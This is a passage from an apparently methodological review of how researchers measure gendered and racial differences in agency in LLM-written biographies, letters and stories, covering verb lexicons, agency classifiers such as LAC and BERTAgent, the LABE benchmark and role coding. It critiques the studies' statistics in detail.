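They addressed both problems with ELMo, an early language model that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it. They trained a classifier on the lexicon's verbs to predict a verb's labels from these numbers, then applied it to every verb in the articles. The verb "push" could then get a different score in "She pushed him away" than in a sentence about pushing society to find the right words.

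To test the power scores, two people read 30 articles that mentioned the comedian Aziz Ansari and rated how powerful 23 people and institutions seemed. The researchers dropped cases where the two ratings differed widely and entities that had too few scored verbs. This left 49 pairs in which one entity was more powerful than the other.

| Method | Share of pairs it ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original lexicon | 57.1% |
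| Counting how often each entity appears | 59.1% |
| Scores that use context | 71.4% |
| The better of the two readers | 83.7% |

The original lexicon got 28 of the 49 pairs right, which is close to chance and no better than counting mentions. Adding context got only seven more pairs right. Field and colleagues did not test agency this way, so the test offers no direct evidence about how well verb scores capture who takes the initiative.

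In *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*, Park, Yan and colleagues collected labels for verbs in context. They took 300 common verbs each in English, Spanish and Russian, found three newspaper phrases for every verb and asked three people to label each phrase. For agency, a single score per verb differed from the score in context in 31% of the English and Russian cases and 35% of the Spanish ones. Some of these differences are probably noise, since three people who often disagree will produce somewhat different averages even for identical phrases.

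When Park and colleagues matched Russian and Spanish verbs with their English translations, the English agency label differed from the native one about half the time. The choice of verb can also change how much agency a biography gives its subject. The English article on Alan Turing uses the low-agency verb "accept" to describe his hormone injections, whereas the Spanish one says he chose them.

The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and used it to compare Wikipedia biographies of 1,340 LGBT people with those of similar non-LGBT people. The LGBT people scored lower on power and agency than their matches in the Russian biographies but higher in the English ones. Such gaps come partly from what editors include. The Russian article on the activist Cleve Jones describes how the deaths of friends and neighbors startled him, a sentence the classifier scored as low in agency. The English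 article focuses on the projects he started.

The best versions of the classifier reached a macro F1 of only 46 to 52 out of 100 for agency, depending on the language. Park and colleagues recommend using it to find articles that people then read, and advise against drawing conclusions from the scores alone.

### War stories in twenty languages

Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, applied Riveter to Wikipedia's accounts of 2,542 battles from 158 wars. Riveter's lexicons are in English, so they machine-translated the articles from 19 other languages. They compared how each language edition portrays the side its speakers fought on with how it portrays the enemy. The English, Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions gave their own side more agency than the enemy, while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions gave their own side less.

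Part of this difference reflects who won. Across the 20 languages, the correlation between the share of battles won and the agency gap was 0.92. Winners attack, capture and defeat, so an accurate history will give them more high-agency verbs. Differences between languages remained after the researchers adjusted for the outcome of each battle, but win, loss or draw only roughly summarizes what happened. Matched prompts avoid much of this problem in LLM output, because the researcher can give Daniel and Laura the same record.

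The translations are a weakness, given what Park and colleagues found. But the main comparison is between two sides in the same article, so translation errors that affect both sides equally cancel out. A second translation service also gave consistent results.

Xia and Gomez-Zara had people check 50 extracted verbs in each of four languages, with the surrounding sentences in view. The agreement among raters can be compared with that of the earlier studies:

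| Study and language | What raters saw | Alpha, power | Alpha, agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, English | Verb with X and Y | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Park and colleagues, English | Newspaper phrase | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Park and colleagues, Russian | Newspaper phrase | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Park and colleagues, Spanish | Newspaper phrase | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Xia and Gomez-Zara, English | Sentence and its neighbors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
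| Xia and Gomez-Zara, Arabic | Sentence and its neighbors | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Xia and Gomez-Zara, Chinese | Sentence and its neighbors | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Xia and Gomez-Zara, Japanese | Sentence and its neighbors | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Arabic raters who saw whole passages agreed much more about agency than people who saw only X and Y, but English and Japanese raters who saw whole passages agreed no better. This suggests that missing context isn't the main reason people disagree about agency. Context seems to matter more for sentiment. Field and colleagues reanalyzed the judgments behind Rashkin's lexicon and found that alpha for the writer's attitude to the agent rose from 0.28 to 0.40 when they stopped pooling different sentences with the same verb.

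The lexicon's agency labels matched the readers' judgments for 64% of the English verbs and up to 76% of the Arabic ones. The English figure rises to 70% without four verbs for which the software had picked the wrong subject. Xia and Gomez-Zara do not report a chance-corrected figure for this comparison, but if the readers used high, moderate and low in the same proportions as the lexicon, chance alone would produce about 63% agreement. Under the same assumption, labeling every verb high in agency would match about 78% of the readers' judgments, more than the lexicon matched overall in any of the four languages.

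### Where verb scores fall short

Scoring verbs assigns each action to the person who performs it. In "Laura carried coffee to the confident, ambitious director", the score for "carried" goes to Laura, and the adjectives describing the director no longer raise Laura's agency score.

Verb-based scoring depends on the software finding the people in a text, and it can miss most of them. Field and colleagues read ten of their articles and listed 28 entities that appeared at least three times, of which their pipeline had found four. The 50-verb checks in the war study could not reveal missed people, because they covered only verbs that the software had already extracted. Missed pronouns would bias a comparison if they were more common for one group, for example if a program handled "she" better than a singular "they".

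Parsing can also attribute an action to a group whose members did not perform it. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, applied the agency lexicon to three decades of *New York Times* coverage of LGBTQ people and found false high-agency labels where the group's name only modified the subject. In a sentence like "The gay marriage debate dominated the session", the subject of "dominated" is the debate, not gay people.

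Scores can mislead even when the parse is correct. The Arabic article on the Al-Fashaga conflict reports that Sudan's Foreign Ministry condemned an incursion by an Ethiopian aircraft, and verbs like "condemned" can raise a side's score even when it only objected. Irony has a similar effect, since "Ben conquered the last slice of cake" can count as a victory. The average also gives every verb equal weight, so a decision that saves the village has the same weight as opening a lunchbox, and it doesn't measure a character's role in the whole plot.

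The lexicon has no scale for communion, either. "Rescued" scores high on both agency and power, but a rescue is also an act of care. A model that described women as devoted rescuers and men as ambitious executives might therefore show no gender gap on either scale.

A larger problem is that generated biographies convey much of a person's agency through words other than verbs. Field and colleagues suspect that adjectives, descriptive nouns and whether the text quotes the person also matter. "Laura was responsible for the budget" puts her in charge through the adjective "responsible", since the verb is only "was". "Laura, the head of planning, resigned" conveys her rank through a noun.

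The two hospital biographies from the start may leave little to score. Daniel and Laura both "joined" and both "earned", so those verbs don't distinguish them. Daniel "took charge of a team of twelve", but the lookup finds only "take", which has the same score whether someone takes charge or takes notes. Laura "was a valued part" of the team, which describes no action. The remaining contrast is that Daniel "rebuilt" the admissions process and Laura "helped to rebuild" it. A rater who sees only "X helped Y" may well picture X as stronger than Y. If so, "helped" would raise Laura's score, even though it gives her the assistant's role here.

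## Classifiers that label sentences as agentic or communal

An agency classifier labels or scores a whole sentence, whereas word lists and verb scores break a phrase like "took charge of a team of twelve" into separate words. Researchers train a language model to predict the labels of sentences already marked as agentic or communal, then run it on new text.

### The first agency classifier

In 2023, Wan and colleagues trained a classifier to label sentences in reference letters as agentic or communal. Their prompts for the Kelly and Joseph letters gave almost no facts about the candidate. For a larger experiment, they took biographies from Wikipedia, changed the names and pronouns to make male and female versions, and asked two LLMs to write letters from them. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 letters, half of them for men, and Alpaca, an early open model, wrote 4,228 usable ones.

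ChatGPT produced the training examples by rewriting online biographies in an agentic style and in a communal style. BERT, a small language model from 2018, was then fine-tuned on most of the roughly 600 results. It labeled about 90% of the held-out examples correctly.

Both LLMs wrote a higher share of agentic sentences for men. The difference divided by its standard error was 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca, far above the threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. These values are high partly because there were many letters. If the scores varied equally for men and women, ChatGPT's difference was about 0.27 standard deviations, and a random letter for a man would be more agentic than a random letter for a woman about 58% of the time. In one pair of letters based on the same biography, the man was "a true original" and the woman could "collaborate well with others".

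Wan and colleagues also examined sentences that went beyond the facts in the biography. In women's letters, these invented sentences were significantly less agentic than the letter as a whole. Wan and colleagues interpret this as the model amplifying bias when it makes things up, but their tests don't establish that. For men, they tested whether the invented sentences were *more* agentic than the whole letter, and the p-value was 1.00 for both LLMs, so the men's invented sentences were less agentic too. Perhaps LLMs pad every letter with pleasantries. To establish amplification, they would have to show that the drop was larger for women than for men.

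### Building the LAC dataset

The 2023 classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 66.49% when Wan and Chang tested it on sentences from their own LAC dataset, even though ChatGPT had written the examples in both LAC and the classifier's original dataset. The classifier was trained on rewritten biographies, whereas the LAC test used single sentences.

They built LAC in five steps:

1. They split biographies from WikiBio, a collection drawn from Wikipedia, into sentences. They dropped the first two and the last, which usually give the birth date and current status.
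2. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, rewrote each sentence twice. The prompt asked for one agentic version, defined as "more achievement-oriented", and one communal version, defined as "more social or service-oriented".
3. Two native English speakers labeled every rewritten sentence as agentic, neutral or communal. The researchers removed any sentence that either annotator marked as incomplete or meaningless.
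4. Each remaining sentence received the majority label among three votes: one from each annotator, and one for the style that the prompt had requested. A third person decided the few cases in which all three differed.
5. The researchers removed the ambiguous sentences.

After filtering, 3,724 sentences remained, 1,914 agentic and 1,810 communal. Each original sentence was rewritten in both styles, so "he" is about equally common under both labels. In real biographies, sentences about men may be agentic more often, and a classifier trained on them could learn to treat "he" as a sign of agency.

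The prompt included an example of each style. One person had spent seven years "being in charge of people and projects", and the other had spent them "being a part of" various teams and projects. Daniel and Laura differ in almost exactly this way, so a classifier trained on LAC should handle them with little trouble, even though the verb lexicon failed on them.

Wan and Chang fine-tuned BERT on 2,979 of the sentences and tested it on 373. It labeled 342 correctly, an accuracy of 91.69%. Llama 2, a much larger model, reached 88.20% after fine-tuning, but 54.34% when given only the definitions and one example of each label.

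As with word counts, errors unrelated to the group hide part of a real difference. Suppose that a classifier with accuracy a makes mistakes equally often on agentic and communal sentences, whoever they describe. Then

measured difference = (2a − 1) × true difference

If the classifier's errors don't depend on the group, the measured difference is about 83% of the true one at 91.69% accuracy and 33% at 66.49%. The true gap in the 2023 letters could therefore be considerably larger than the measured one. Researchers check for errors that depend on the group by swapping the names and scoring the same text again.

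### BERTAgent and graded scores

*BERTAgent* (Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a classifier that scores each sentence instead of assigning one of two labels. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) describe it as a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained on a large set of text samples generated from existing agency dictionaries and validated by a panel of experts. They define agency as the capacity for goal orientation and the ability to plan and carry out the pursuit of a goal.

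The software's documentation lists scores for some short examples:

| Text | BERTAgent score |
|---|---|
| striving to achieve my goals | 0.73 |
| this politician runs for office and he will lead us | 0.58 |
| hard working individual | 0.44 |
| this car runs on gasoline with lead | −0.03 |
| hardly working individual | −0.57 |
| unable to survive | −0.57 |
| struggling to achieve my goals | −0.67 |

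The scores distinguish "lead" the metal from "lead" the verb, which the toy word list failed to do with Marta's pipes. They also distinguish "hard working" from "hardly working".

As in the verb lexicon, a negative score means that a sentence lacks agency, not that it is communal, so the score can't show whether a model describes women as more caring. The advantage is that a sentence about a nurse who fights to get a patient treated can score high on agency without anyone having to label it either agentic or communal.

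The low-scoring examples are also discouraging in tone, so they don't show that the tool separates agency from sentiment. The phrase about struggling to achieve a goal scores lower than "unable to survive", even though someone who is struggling to achieve a goal is still pursuing it. The documentation recommends the tool for short utterances, so a researcher would need to split a biography into sentences first.

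Word lists let a critic see which words produced a result, and a neural classifier normally does not. Aghababaei and colleagues recover some of this with a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a blank input x₀, moves gradually to the real sentence x, and adds up how much each word changes the classifier's output F along the way. The contributions aᵢ of the individual words then satisfy

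Σ aᵢ = F(x) − F(x₀)

If the blank input scores 0 and the sentence scores 0.73, the words' contributions sum to 0.73. If "striving" accounts for most of a score, a critic can see that and object. The method explains the classifier's output but does not guarantee that the output is right.

### How LABE turns labels into a bias score

LABE, the benchmark that Wan and Chang built around the LAC classifier, has 5,400 prompts for three types of text. A typical biography prompt asks for a personal biography of Nia, a 30-year-old Black female chef. The biographies and the reference letters each use every combination of the same details:

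4 races × 2 genders × 5 names × 5 ages × 12 occupations = 2,400 prompts

Reviews of professors use 15 academic departments instead of age and occupation, which gives 600 prompts. Every prompt states the person's race and gender and gives a name that ChatGPT suggested as popular in that group. The occupations lean heavily toward the arts and entertainment, and include no doctors, engineers or managers.

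The classifier labels every sentence in the output. LABE then computes the ratio gap for each group:

ratio gap = % agentic − % communal

The ratio gap is the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal sentences. Since every sentence gets one of the two labels, the gap equals 2 × (% agentic) − 100, so a five-point difference in the share of agentic sentences becomes a ten-point difference in the gap.

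Wan and Chang also scored human-written biographies. In the men's biographies, 68.87% of sentences were agentic, for a ratio gap of 37.73, compared with 63.81% and a ratio gap of 27.61 in the women's. The ratio gaps differ by 10.12 points.

LABE's main bias score is the variance of the ratio gaps across groups. The mean of the two gaps is 32.67, so each lies 5.06 points away from it, and the sample variance is

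(5.06² + 5.06²) / (2 − 1) ≈ 51.2

With two groups, this score is always half the squared difference between them, so doubling the difference quadruples the score. This can make models seem further apart than they are.

Variance also doesn't show which group a model favors. If the women's biographies had the ratio gap of 37.73 and the men's had 27.61, the score would still be 51.2. A single variance can cover more than two groups, but the direction of the bias is visible only in the ratio gaps themselves.

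### What LABE found in three older models

Wan and Chang tested GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and averaged the results over three runs. All three models are more than two years old and far weaker than current ones, so the results may not hold for newer models. The bedtime-story study found the same gender pattern in newer models, though it counted words instead of classifying sentences.

Texts about men were more agentic than texts about women in all 36 comparisons between men and women of the same race. Averaged over gender, the ratio gap was lowest for texts about Black people in seven of the nine combinations of model and text type, and for texts about Hispanic people in the other two. It was highest for texts about White people in six combinations and for texts about Asian people in the other three.

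Black women had the lowest ratio gap of all eight groups in five of the nine combinations, and Hispanic women had the lowest in the other four. White men had the highest in five, Asian men in three and Hispanic men in one. The paper's title, *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, therefore fits slightly more than half of the lowest results and the same share of the highest.

Wan and Chang conclude that the models show much more intersectional bias, meaning bias across combinations of race and gender, than gender or racial bias alone. Their intersectional score is the variance across all eight groups, and it was the highest of the three scores in seven of the nine combinations. But a high score doesn't require anything special to happen to Black women beyond the separate effects of race and gender. Because every group has the same number of prompts, the three scores are linked by

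V_combined = (4 × V_gender + 6 × V_race + I) / 7

where I measures how far the eight groups depart from simple addition of a race effect and a gender effect. I is zero if being a woman lowers the ratio gap by the same amount in every racial group. Even then, a model with a gender score of 35 and a race score of 35 would have a combined score of 50.

The last column of this table sets I to zero:

| Model and text | Gender | Race | Combined | Combined, if effects only add |
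|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 38.06 | 47.79 | 66.31 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3.5, reviews | 22.25 | 19.35 | 32.14 | 29.3 |
| GPT-3.5, letters | 43.56 | 8.02 | 32.16 | 31.8 |
| Mistral 7B, biographies | 60.29 | 29.99 | 61.36 | 60.2 |
| Mistral 7B, reviews | 36.61 | 48.33 | 63.14 | 62.3 |
| Mistral 7B, letters | 59.06 | 7.90 | 45.63 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 37.10 | 26.82 | 47.40 | 44.2 |
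| Llama 3 8B, reviews | 68.31 | 85.51 | 125.00 | 112.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, letters | 44.93 | 26.29 | 49.94 | 48.2 |

The separate effects of race and gender, added together, account for 89% to 99% of every combined score, and random variation could explain some of the rest. In GPT-3.5's professor reviews, Black women had a ratio gap of −38.51, the lowest of any group. The sum of the separate effects would be −40.6, so these reviews were slightly more agentic than predicted.

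The disadvantage is greatest for Black and Hispanic women, because the gender and race effects both work against them. An audit that looked only at gender or only at race would understate the gap between them and the highest-scoring groups. But the scores give little evidence that the combination of gender and race adds a disadvantage beyond the two separate effects.

### Whether the models are more biased than people

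Wan and Chang also conclude that LLMs show more gender bias in agency than human writers do. Their comparison uses the difference between men's and women's ratio gaps:

| Text | Comparison text | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.12 | 8.49 | 10.87 | 8.51 |
| Professor reviews | 1.86 | 6.57 | 8.14 | 11.51 |
| Reference letters | 4.64 | 9.33 | 10.84 | 9.44 |

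In biographies, two of the three models had a smaller gap than the human text, and Mistral exceeded it by only 0.75 points. Wan and Chang emphasize that an LLM had the largest gap for every type of text. This is weak evidence that LLMs have larger gaps, because each comparison has three LLMs and only one other source. If all four had the same true gap, an LLM would still have the largest measured gap three times in four.

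Wan and Chang could not find a large public collection of human reference letters, so they used the LLM-generated letters from Wan and colleagues as a stand-in. The last row therefore compares letters based on a detailed biography with letters based on a one-line description. The gap was about half as large in the letters based on a biography. A plausible reason is that a model with few facts has to invent more, which leaves more room for stereotypes, although the two sets of letters also came from different models and prompts.

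Professor reviews support the claim best, since the gap was much larger in all three models' reviews than in students' reviews on RateMyProfessors. But the human figure is an average of very uneven results across departments. Reviews of accounting professors had a gap of 43.91 in favor of men, while those of fine arts professors had a gap of 20.77 in favor of women. Some departments had only 10 to 20 reviews of women, so chance could produce large gaps.

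The human-written texts also describe real people with different records, while the LLM prompts are matched, so part of the 10.12-point gap in human biographies may reflect differences in the subjects' careers, such as who had the chance to run a department. A fair comparison would give human writers the same one-line descriptions the models received.

### What the classifier measures

Wan and Chang report that the three labels for each LAC sentence agreed with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.90, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among three or more raters. This is very high compared with the alpha of 0.27 for the agency of single verbs. However, one of the three labels is the style requested in the prompt, so the 0.90 does not measure agreement between two human readers.

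The two human annotators probably agreed well. If the raters used only the agentic and communal labels, a kappa of 0.90 implies that about 7.5% of the sentences had one dissenting vote. Even if the two annotators disagreed on all of those sentences, they agreed on more than 92% of the total, for a kappa of about 0.85.

The bigger problem is that the sentences were easy to classify. GPT-3.5 wrote each one to sound clearly agentic or clearly communal, the annotators used the same definitions and examples, and the researchers then removed the ambiguous cases. The test set has the same origin as the training set, so the 91.69% accuracy applies to exaggerated contrasts, while ordinary biographies contain many sentences that nobody wrote to illustrate either style. Wan and Chang do not report a human check of the classifier's labels on the biographies, reviews and letters that LABE scores. The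 2023 classifier's drop from 90% to 66.49% shows how much accuracy can depend on the test set.

**The missing neutral label** adds to the problem. Annotators could call a sentence neutral, but the classifier must label every sentence agentic or communal. One of the paper's examples is a nine-sentence review of a professor called Carmen. The last sentence tells students that they won't be disappointed, which has nothing to do with Carmen's agency, yet its label moves the review's ratio gap by 22 points.

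Neutral sentences matter less when they are equally common in texts about both groups. Daniel's and Laura's biographies both begin by stating that they joined the planning office in 2015. Suppose the classifier correctly labels Daniel's second sentence agentic and Laura's communal. If it labels the shared opening sentence agentic, Daniel has a ratio gap of 100 and Laura has 0. If it labels that sentence communal, they have 0 and −100. The difference between them is 100 either way, but their individual gaps mean little because they depend on how the classifier labels the neutral sentence.

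This makes it hard to interpret the large differences in how often human and generated sentences are labeled agentic. The classifier labeled about 78% of the sentences in students' reviews as agentic, but only about 34% in GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 may have written much more about professors' warmth than students did. The classifier may also tend to label blunt remarks about exams or homework as agentic, although they belong in neither category.

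**The instructions also define agentic language narrowly.** Wan and Chang describe it as assertive, influential and ready to initiate tasks, but the instructions to GPT-3.5 and the annotators define it only as "more achievement-oriented". In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the instrument does not fully follow the definition.

The results for human biographies suggest that the way the instructions define "agentic" and "communal" matters. Across 28 professions, female painters had the highest share of agentic sentences of any group, at 84.86%, compared with 76.84% for male surgeons. Female pastors had the lowest, at 44.04%. A painter's biography often consists of exhibitions and prizes, which count as achievements. Much of a pastor's leadership consists of serving people, which the instructions define as communal.

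Wan and Chang cite the large gender gaps among pastors, architects and software engineers as support for the classifier, since men dominate all three professions. But the gap was also large among yoga teachers, at 21.79 points, and only 9.46 points among surgeons, so its size doesn't track male dominance closely.

The classifier labels whole sentences rather than the people in them. If it labeled "Laura carried coffee to the confident, ambitious director" as agentic in a biography of Laura, it would attribute the director's qualities to her. Verb-based scoring avoids this mistake.

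### Fairness instructions and selective rewriting

Wan and Chang compared two ways to reduce gaps in language agency. The first added an instruction to "display no biases in language agency across gender or race", which they tested on 96 randomly chosen prompts per type of text. The second was their own method, Mitigation via Selective Rewrite (MSR). The model first writes a text as usual, and the LAC classifier labels each sentence. The model then receives the text and the labels, with instructions to make the communal sentences more agentic.

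The table gives the average of the gender, race and combined scores from the published 2025 version of the paper:

| Model and text | No change | Fairness instruction | MSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 65.83 | 29.86 | 33.31 |
| GPT-3.5, reviews | 43.28 | 37.55 | 19.30 |
| GPT-3.5, letters | 32.74 | 39.10 | 19.59 |
| Mistral 7B, biographies | 42.41 | 33.67 | 26.13 |
| Mistral 7B, reviews | 31.95 | 74.48 | 63.81 |
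| Mistral 7B, letters | 33.65 | 86.39 | 22.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 33.17 | 85.92 | 38.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, reviews | 60.19 | 9.48 | 73.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, letters | 44.35 | 33.62 | 13.67 |

The fairness instruction lowered the score in five cases and raised it in four, more than doubling it in three of those four. This unreliability is not very surprising, because the model writes Laura's letter without access to Daniel's and so cannot check whether the two are equally agentic. MSR lowered the score in six cases and raised it in three. MSR gave the lowest score in five cases, the fairness instruction in two, and leaving the text alone in the other two.

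A higher score does not necessarily mean more bias against women, because the score is a variance and doesn't show which gender has the larger ratio gap. The fairness instruction raised the gender score for GPT-3.5's reviews from 6.35 to 15.50, but in the reviews written with the instruction, the women's ratio gap was 5.13 points higher than the men's. In the full benchmark without the instruction, the men's gap was 6.57 points higher.

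The sample is also too small for most of these comparisons. An even split would leave only 12 prompts for each combination of race and gender. For GPT-3.5's biographies, the combined score without mitigation was 66.31 on all 2,400 prompts but 130.89 on the sample. For Mistral's reviews, the gender score was 36.61 on the full set but 0.05 on the sample. These differences come only from the choice of prompts, yet they are as large as many of the apparent effects of mitigation.

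MSR made texts about every group more agentic, but this does not necessarily narrow the gaps between groups. In Mistral's reviews, the share of agentic sentences rose from 41.96% to 68.65% for Black men but only from 37.95% to 51.34% for Black women. The figures before rewriting match those from the full set of prompts, so part of this difference may come from the smaller sample.

Even the improvements are hard to interpret, because the classifier that selects which sentences to rewrite also scores the result. If it wrongly labels a phrase as agentic, MSR can lower the bias score by adding that phrase to the texts. Borchers and colleagues had the same problem with their word lists. Human readers or a classifier trained on different data, such as BERTAgent, could provide an independent check.

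Rewriting raised the agentic share of Carmen's review from 44.44% to 55.56%, or one more agentic sentence out of nine. Her "unique perspective" became "unique and strategic", and she now helped students keep up by "implementing effective teaching strategies", but a student choosing a course learns little from either change.

Some edits also add claims. The instructions for MSR include a model answer about a lawyer called Jenny, who is "always warm and helpful" to her coworkers. In the recommended rewrite, she shows "great leadership in her team", although nothing in the original suggests that she leads anyone. In a real reference letter, the signer would be vouching for leadership they may never have seen.

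## Finding the roles that characters play in generated stories

A classifier can label every sentence of a story correctly and still miss what the story implies about a character. Here is an invented story with an older protagonist:

> Rosa was 74 and had run the village bakery for forty years. One morning the till froze and a queue formed at the door. She checked the cable, read the manual and phoned the supplier. Her grandson Leo came in for a roll. He held down two buttons until the screen lit up. Rosa served every customer by noon.

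Leo fixes the till, although Rosa acts more often. She runs a business, checks, reads, phones and serves, while he only comes in and holds down two buttons. No sentence portrays her as weak, and a classifier would probably label most of her sentences agentic. The story never states that her three attempts failed, so a reader has to infer this from the order of events. Changing "He" to "She" in the fifth sentence would make Rosa the one who fixes the till.

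Rescuer, dependant and subordinate are roles that characters have in relation to one another, often over a whole plot, so a role may not be visible in any single sentence. Word counts like those of Muthukumarana and colleagues also miss these roles.

### How role coding works

Role coding means recording what part each character plays in a story. It has four steps:

1. Identify the characters and link all mentions of the same one.
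2. Work out which social group each character belongs to, from a stated age, a pronoun or a name.
3. Ask the same questions about every story, each with a fixed set of possible answers.
4. Compare how often each answer occurs for different groups.

For Rosa's story, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who is the protagonist? | Rosa, 74 |
| Who solves the central problem? | Another character |
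| Who helps the protagonist? | Someone younger |
| Who makes the protagonist's decisions? | Rosa |

Rosa gets help, but nobody overrules her. If Leo had also told her to sell the bakery for her own good, and she had done so, only the answer about decisions would change.

Coding a story takes some judgment. A coder who thinks the central problem is the frozen till will credit Leo, but one who thinks it is the queue may credit Rosa, who served everyone in it. Researchers therefore need to check that different coders agree. They also need many stories, because a single story in which a grandson fixes a till is not evidence of bias.

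### Inferring what an event implies

Researchers tried to automate part of this before language models could answer questions about a whole story. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (Huang, Brahman and colleagues, 2021) distinguished explicit from implicit bias. "Women are weak" is explicit, while "Women cry" is implicit because it leaves the reader to infer that women are emotionally weak.

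GPT-2, an early language model, generated 9,796 stories of a few short sentences each. Software treated the most frequently mentioned character as the protagonist and used pronouns to identify that character's gender. It then replaced all the characters with placeholders, so that "Tina made spaghetti for her boyfriend" became "Protagonist made spaghetti for CharacterA".

Huang and colleagues next used COMeT, a model trained to infer unstated commonsense facts about events. From the spaghetti sentence, COMeT inferred that the protagonist is friendly and wants to feed someone, and that the other person feels grateful. The researchers then scored these inferred words with word lists. Word lists work better on COMeT's output than on raw stories, because COMeT has already turned the events into words for traits and feelings.

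The inferences about male protagonists were closer in meaning to words for intellect, and those about female protagonists were closer to words for appearance. Money, power and risk were more common as inferred motives for men, while family was more common for women.

The placeholders are a strength of the design because COMeT's input did not show whether Tina or Tom made the spaghetti, so its output could not differ between a woman and a man for the same event. Huang and colleagues warn that COMeT might still introduce some gender bias, for example if it has learned stereotypes about people who cook.

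They also trained a classifier to guess the protagonist's gender from the inferences alone. It was right 68.15% of the time, which they take as evidence of significant implicit bias. However, 3,619 of the 5,697 protagonists with an identified gender were male. If the test stories had the same mix, always guessing "male" would be right 63.5% of the time, so the inferences would have added only about five percentage points.

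The method also can't identify most roles, because COMeT receives one event at a time. It might infer from the two buttons that Leo is helpful, but it could not connect his success with Rosa's three failures.

### Putting the roles in the prompt

*Laissez-Faire Harms* specifies the roles in the prompt, so there is no need to work out from the story who helps whom. One prompt is for a story about an "American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class". The star is the dominant character and the struggling student is the subordinate one. The prompt doesn't mention race or gender, so the model determines who fills each role.

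The study covers 50 scenarios from school, work and personal relationships. Each scenario has a prompt with unequal roles and a neutral one, such as a request for a story about a student who excels in science. Five models from 2023 (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) each wrote 1,000 stories for each of the 100 prompts, 500,000 in total.

The subordination ratio compares how common a group is in the two roles:

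R_sub = p(group | subordinate) / p(group | dominant)

A ratio of 1 means that the group is equally common in both sets of roles, and a higher ratio means that the group is more common among the struggling students, patients and new employees than among the star students, doctors and bosses.

The ratio is easier to interpret as a percentage. If the stories contain equally many dominant and subordinate characters, Bayes' rule gives

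R_sub = p(subordinate | group) / p(dominant | group)

and the share of the group's characters who are subordinate is R_sub / (1 + R_sub). A ratio of 4 means that 80% of them are subordinate.

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, a later version of the same study, report the median ratio across the five models. The percentages in this table come from the conversion above:

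| Group | School | Work | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.45 (31% subordinate) | 3.75 (79%) | 2.18 (69%) |
| Asian men | 7.70 (89%) | 0.86 (46%) | 1.46 (59%) |

The ratio of 0.86 for Asian men at work does not differ significantly from 1. The ratio was 0.25 for White women at school and 0.69 for White men at work. Pooling the three settings would hide most of these differences, since the models tended to make women the star students and men the bosses.

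Individual names show larger differences. These are counts from the school stories with unequal roles, over all five models:

| Name | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling ÷ star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 134 | undefined |

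Five models each ran 15 school prompts 1,000 times, producing 75,000 of these stories. The struggling student was called Maria in about 18% of them. In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria has recently moved from Mexico, and John tutors her in Spanish, her native language. The story portrays both characters sympathetically. Amari, a name more common among Black Americans, is the main exception in the table, but the stories about Amari as a star student all came from PaLM 2, which used the name repeatedly.

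The study's best-known ratios, which are in the hundreds and thousands, come from a different calculation. Shieh and colleagues keep only characters whose names are associated with one race above some threshold, calculate the ratio, and repeat this for every threshold from 1% to 100%. They then take the median of these ratios, which is 1,308.6 for Latino men in Claude 2.0's school stories.

These ratios are unstable because their denominators are tiny. If Juan had been the star student in 24 stories instead of 12, his ratio would have fallen from 184 to 92. Very large ratios also exaggerate differences. A ratio of 184 means that 99.5% of a group's characters are subordinate, and a ratio of 1,309 means that 99.9% are. There is strong evidence that these models almost never made Juan the star, but it doesn't matter much whether the ratio is in the hundreds or the thousands.

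### Inferring race from a name

A fictional character can't report their own race, and most of the stories give only a first name. Shieh and colleagues therefore estimate how strongly each name is associated with each race:

ℓ_race(name) = p(name, race) / p(name)

The measure is the share of real people with a given name who identify with a given race. For most groups, the data come from Florida voter records, which cover 27.4 million people and about 447,000 first names. By this measure, 72.3% of people named Maria identify as Latino, and 88.0% of people named John identify as White.

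Each character then counts fractionally toward several groups. One Maria adds 0.723 to the Latino total and 0.277 to the others combined. Averaging over the n characters in a role gives the race's share of that role:

p(race) = (1/n) Σ ℓ_race(nameᵢ)

Fractional counting avoids declaring every Maria to be Latina, but it also makes the ratios much smaller than the counts for individual names suggest. Suppose that a model writes 100 struggling students, 20 of them called Maria, and 100 star students, one of them called Maria. All the other names are 5% Latino. The Latino share is then

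(20 × 0.723 + 80 × 0.05) / 100 ≈ 18.5%

among the struggling students and

(1 × 0.723 + 99 × 0.05) / 100 ≈ 5.7%

among the stars. The ratio for the group is about 3.3, although the ratio for the name Maria is 20. This helps explain why the group ratios in the study are mostly single digits while those for strongly associated names run into the hundreds.

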